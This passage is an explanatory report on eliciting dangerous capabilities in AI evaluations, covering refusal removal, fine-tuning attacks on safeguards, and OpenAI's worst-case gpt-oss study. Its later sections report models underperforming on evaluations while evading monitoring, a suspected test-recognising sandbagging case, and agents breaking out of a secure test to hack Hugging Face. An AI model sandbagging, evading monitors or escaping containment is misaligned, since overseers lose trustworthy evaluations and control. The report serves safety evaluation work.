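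They also show that a model can resist training without behaving differently. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges some of the numbers that describe a layer's effect and adds another layer that cancels the change. The model gives the same answers as before, but its loss curves very sharply in some directions. Training has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in those directions, so the weights hardly move in the others.

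A direction with high curvature can greatly slow training in other directions. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size and c is the curvature in that direction. Training is stable only if η is below 2/c in every direction. With a single direction where c = 1, and η = 0.1, the error falls to 1% of its original size in 44 steps. If a second direction has a curvature of 10,000, η must be below 0.0002. At η = 0.0001, the same improvement in the first direction takes about 46,000 steps, and an evaluator who stopped after 1,000 would have removed less than 10% of the error there.

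Applying the edit to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes under 15 seconds. The edit also slightly weakens the indirect argument against gradient hacking, because it shows that weights can preserve a model's behaviour while slowing ordinary training. However, a person still has to make the edit from outside the model. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who knows enough about this kind of protection can undo it with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

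### How much effort is enough?

When a weak attempt to change a model's behaviour fails, a stronger one may still succeed. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against short fine-tuning runs of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After such a run, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B was 0.07 with the tuned defence, compared with 0.56 with Booster's default settings. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the defences tuned in this way kept the score below 0.82. These scores measure refusals more than knowledge, but an evaluator who tried only the short run would similarly have underestimated what stronger fine-tuning could do.

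*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only make this harder. Developers also tend to overestimate their own defences. According to Hossain and colleagues, an earlier version of that review found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best methods withstand several hundred.

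It also helps to test the model during training and not just before and after. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model whose protection fails at step 50 and one whose protection lasts until step 400 can look identical at the end. They test models every 100 steps and calculate

(1 − h) × g,

where h is the score on hazardous biology and g is the average score on general tests. A protected model with h = 25% and g = 60% gets 0.45. If its general score collapses to 15%, it gets only 0.11, even though its hazardous score hasn't risen.

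This happened to a Llama model with TAR. Over 500 steps, it averaged about 8% on hazardous biology and 14% on the general tests. Both scores are well below chance, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieved its apparent safety by breaking the model. The low score on hazardous biology therefore can't show that the knowledge was missing, and an evaluator would need to repair or replace the damaged model before drawing any conclusion.

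O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and fine-tuned them on more distinct examples, and for more steps, than in any comparable earlier study they knew of. The models still scored low, which is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a short run with no gain. The result is convincing largely because the researchers also knew what they had filtered out. Without that knowledge, an evaluator could say only that the ability hadn't appeared after a stated number of runs, examples and steps.

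## How are these interventions used to assess dangerous capabilities?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though no test can prove that it lacks an ability. In practice, they compare the model's best measured score with a threshold. If the tests fail to bring out an ability, developers treat the model as if it didn't have that ability.

### From a harm to a score

Evaluators start from a harm they want to prevent, such as someone with no training making a known biological weapon. They can't test that directly, so they look for a step at which such a person would probably fail and write harmless questions that require the same skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes one such test. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used,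 with three questions on each about why an experiment had failed. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, became the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, calls this a bottleneck assessment. Developers can also compare a model with others that are already available, or simulate a whole attack. All of these methods require what the Forum calls "proper elicitation of model capabilities" before evaluators compare results. Fine-tuning and removing refusals are part of this elicitation step.

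If a test underestimates a model's capabilities, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it, and to have safeguards during development as well if the capability is "Critical". A model that scored just below one of these thresholds because it refused some questions would not be subject to that threshold's requirements.

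Overestimating a dangerous capability also has drawbacks. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned that its extra security checks on GPT-6 Astra can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. But a developer can relax an unnecessary check later.

Elicitation therefore matters most when a model is near a threshold. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and later concluded that the model had them. Once a model is at the highest level for cyber capabilities, better elicitation can't move it to a stricter one.

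### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version as open-weight models. Testing the models only as released would have shown little about what people could turn them into, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results.

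The team imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, as described earlier, and then trained one version of the model for biology and another for cybersecurity.

The effect of refusals was clearest on a biology test with long written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model refused far less on the other three main biology tests, which mostly contained harmless questions, so removing refusals could reveal less on them.

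For the biology version, the researchers combined the refusal training with training on biology problems and web browsing. In early tests, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers created extra training examples for that skill, but the model still fell short of the experts on it.

OpenAI interpreted the scores by comparing them with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat this version by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was also below High because, even after this training, it did no better than o3 overall.

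The researchers also asked what the release would add to the open models people could already download. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open model tested, though often by a small margin. Without the extra training or a browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most of the biology tests. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the release added.

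In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder, professional ones. Its score stayed below o3's, and its slight increase was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals can't explain this result. Browsing didn't help much, because the trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Many of its failures came from poor planning, such as waiting too long for slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and training on a few hundred security puzzles apparently did little to correct these problems.

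The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but the defenders of a live system would be more likely to notice them.

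OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released gpt-oss and kept the weights of the fine-tuned versions private.

### How convincing was the result?

The study is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone, but its conclusion still depends on how capable o3 was. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that hard to check. METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures, so the study's conclusion depended heavily on that test.

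In response, OpenAI added training data closer to the test and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance. It reported adopting nine of the recommendations. METR counted eight and considered another, a request for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them, so although outsiders can see how much fine-tuning raised the scores, they can't tell how close the result came to those thresholds.

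Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some ability. They had fairly little training data, used simple software tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They warn against judging each open model only by how much danger it adds beyond the last one, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through steps that each look small.

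### What developers do with their newest models

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra using prompting and *scaffolding* (software that gives the model tools and organises its work). It describes the scores as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that fine-tuning, among other things, could raise them. For the four biology tests linked to the High threshold, it also calculated each score with every refusal counted as correct.

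| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment matters most on the test of tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that experts rarely write down. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 questions that the model refused or only partly answered for safety reasons. The model would have scored about 70% if it had guessed on those 16, and 86% if it had done as well on them as on the other 44. The threshold lies between these two scores, so the adjusted score doesn't show whether the model would have passed. A version of the model without refusals could answer the 16 questions.

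Counting open refusals as correct answers is a cautious way to score them. It doesn't account for questions a model answers badly on purpose, because those answers look like ordinary mistakes. It also can't correct for poor prompts or a weak scaffold.

OpenAI tested helpful-only models on the harder biology tasks linked to the Critical threshold, and their scores differed little from Astra's. On a task about how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 respectively, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore don't seem to have kept Astra below these thresholds. But removing refusals doesn't train a model on the task, so the results don't show how task-specific fine-tuning would have changed the scores.

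Anthropic also tests helpful-only models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several from different stages of training. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The final model refused, so testing it alone would not have shown how capable it was. The helpful-only version "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation".

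Anthropic released another model in two forms in June 2026. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 measures what the public can easily get from the model, but an evaluator has to test Mythos 5 to learn what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

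Google DeepMind treats concealment partly as an ability to measure. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which concern whether a model understands its circumstances and can act without its overseers noticing. Under the framework, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment before the risk becomes critical. A model without these abilities would probably be bad at sandbagging. But a model that has them could underperform on the test for them, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators had a good way to bring the abilities out.

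Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch sandbagging. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This strengthens the case for checks that don't depend on what the model writes about its own behaviour, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. There are other possible explanations, because the two groups used different tests and OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, which could lower a score without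 any concealment. Training copies of both versions on a few correct solutions and testing them again would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to methods, such as fine-tuning, that reduce the risk of missing an ability, including because of sandbagging. Developers also have to match the effort that realistic misusers could make, which is the first of the two purposes of elicitation described earlier.

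The Code does not require task-specific fine-tuning in every evaluation. A developer could argue that prompting is enough for a closed model that users can't train. That argument is stronger for misuse through the normal service than for stolen weights or a model that underperforms without being instructed to.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models and develops methods. It took part in the auditing game, which led to a recommendation to train on the evaluated task, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. Access to a model doesn't necessarily include permission to change its weights.

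### Who can change the weights?

Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, so outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests and try stronger ones. For the same reason, it matters less whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. If an attacker could teach the model a dangerous skill at a realistic cost, the developer needs to know before release. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss far more heavily than was needed to undo its refusals.

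Outside evaluators of a closed model depend on the access its developer gives them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in June 2026 for which OpenAI switched off its biological content filters. These filters are separate programs that block hazardous questions before they reach the model, so switching them off doesn't undo the model's safety training. In another test, SecureBio found that OpenAI models regularly steered dual-use questions towards safer answers. An evaluator can't tell from such an answer whether the model was capable of giving the more hazardous one.

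Restrictions on access can also prevent a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic's data-retention rules.

Developers can give outsiders a helpful-only version of a model, or let them fine-tune the model through a controlled service that doesn't give them the weights. Developers can also do the fine-tuning themselves and have someone review it, as OpenAI did with METR. METR worked from a draft, a description of the training data and records of tests on an earlier model. It signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. Such a review can find weak methods, but a reviewer who doesn't run the training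 can't easily tell whether the developer rigged it.

### What fine-tuning every model would cost

The best argument for routine fine-tuning is that a small amount often works. In the 2024 study, one correct solution and about an hour on one GPU were often enough to unlock a locked model. The hypothetical attacker in the worst-case study of gpt-oss had a budget of over a million dollars. An evaluator can therefore check for suppression on every important test without doing a worst-case study each time.

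Demonstrations may cost more than computing because experts have to write or check them. Developers also need separate problems for training and testing, which leaves few for each when a benchmark is small. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, has only 156 questions.

Fine-tuning may also harm the way a reasoning model works. In the gpt-oss study, supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions didn't improve gpt-oss's cyber score. The researchers suspected that the difference in style might be part of the problem, but having gpt-oss reword the solutions first didn't help either. The model may have had no hidden cyber ability to bring out, but an evaluator who sees no gain should still check whether the training harmed the model's reasoning.

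Fine-tuning can also produce a model more dangerous than the one under test, because it refuses less often and is better at a harmful task. Someone could steal it, or it could cause harm during the test. In July 2026, according to Bensinger, OpenAI agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and encrypts stored copies of Astra. Evaluators can reduce the danger by training on harmless tasks that need the same skill, and by deleting the trained copies when they no longer need them.

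These drawbacks are a good reason to limit heavy training in dangerous subjects, but a weaker reason to avoid a few short runs on harmless problems, particularly when a model scores close to a threshold or its developer is about to publish its weights.

### A worked example

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a closed model could help a novice repair failed laboratory experiments. The institute writes 300 harmless short-answer questions and sets a threshold of 50% based on experts' scores. It keeps 240 questions for the final test and uses the other 60 for training and choosing settings. These numbers are invented.

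1. **Test the original model with several prompts and tools.** With the best combination, it answers 31% of the questions correctly, gets 54% wrong and refuses 15%. Even if every refusal had been a correct answer, it would have scored only 46%. The institute continues, because the wrong answers could also be hiding ability.

2. **Remove the refusals.** The developer supplies a helpful-only version, which answers every question and scores 38%. Its results on harmless reasoning problems match the original's, so the change doesn't seem to have damaged it. If there were no such version, the institute could ask to remove the refusal direction or fine-tune away the refusals.

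3. **Fine-tune on correct solutions.** The institute trains copies of the helpful-only version on a few expert solutions, using five random seeds and several training lengths. It picks the best copy on questions set aside from the 60, so that the choice doesn't inflate the final result. On the 240 test questions, this copy scores 52%.

4. **Run the same training on a comparison model.** An older model from the same family, which is known to be poor at this task, gains 4 points. The tested model gained 14 points over its helpful-only score, so teaching and practice with the format probably don't explain most of the gain. Taking off 4 points would leave 48%.

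5. **Compare the result with the threshold.** With 240 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the institute can't confidently place either 48% or 52% below the line. It recommends the stronger safeguards. Had it stopped after removing refusals, it would have reported a score 12 points below the threshold.

If fine-tuning had produced no gain, the institute would have checked the training loss and general abilities for signs of a failed run, then tried other settings. If it had lacked good solutions to train on, it could have trained the model with rewards or added noise to the weights, and placed less trust in a negative result. If the developer had planned to publish the weights, the institute would also have needed to train the model for longer and with tools, on the scale of the gpt-oss study, to estimate how much capability a well-funded attacker could add.
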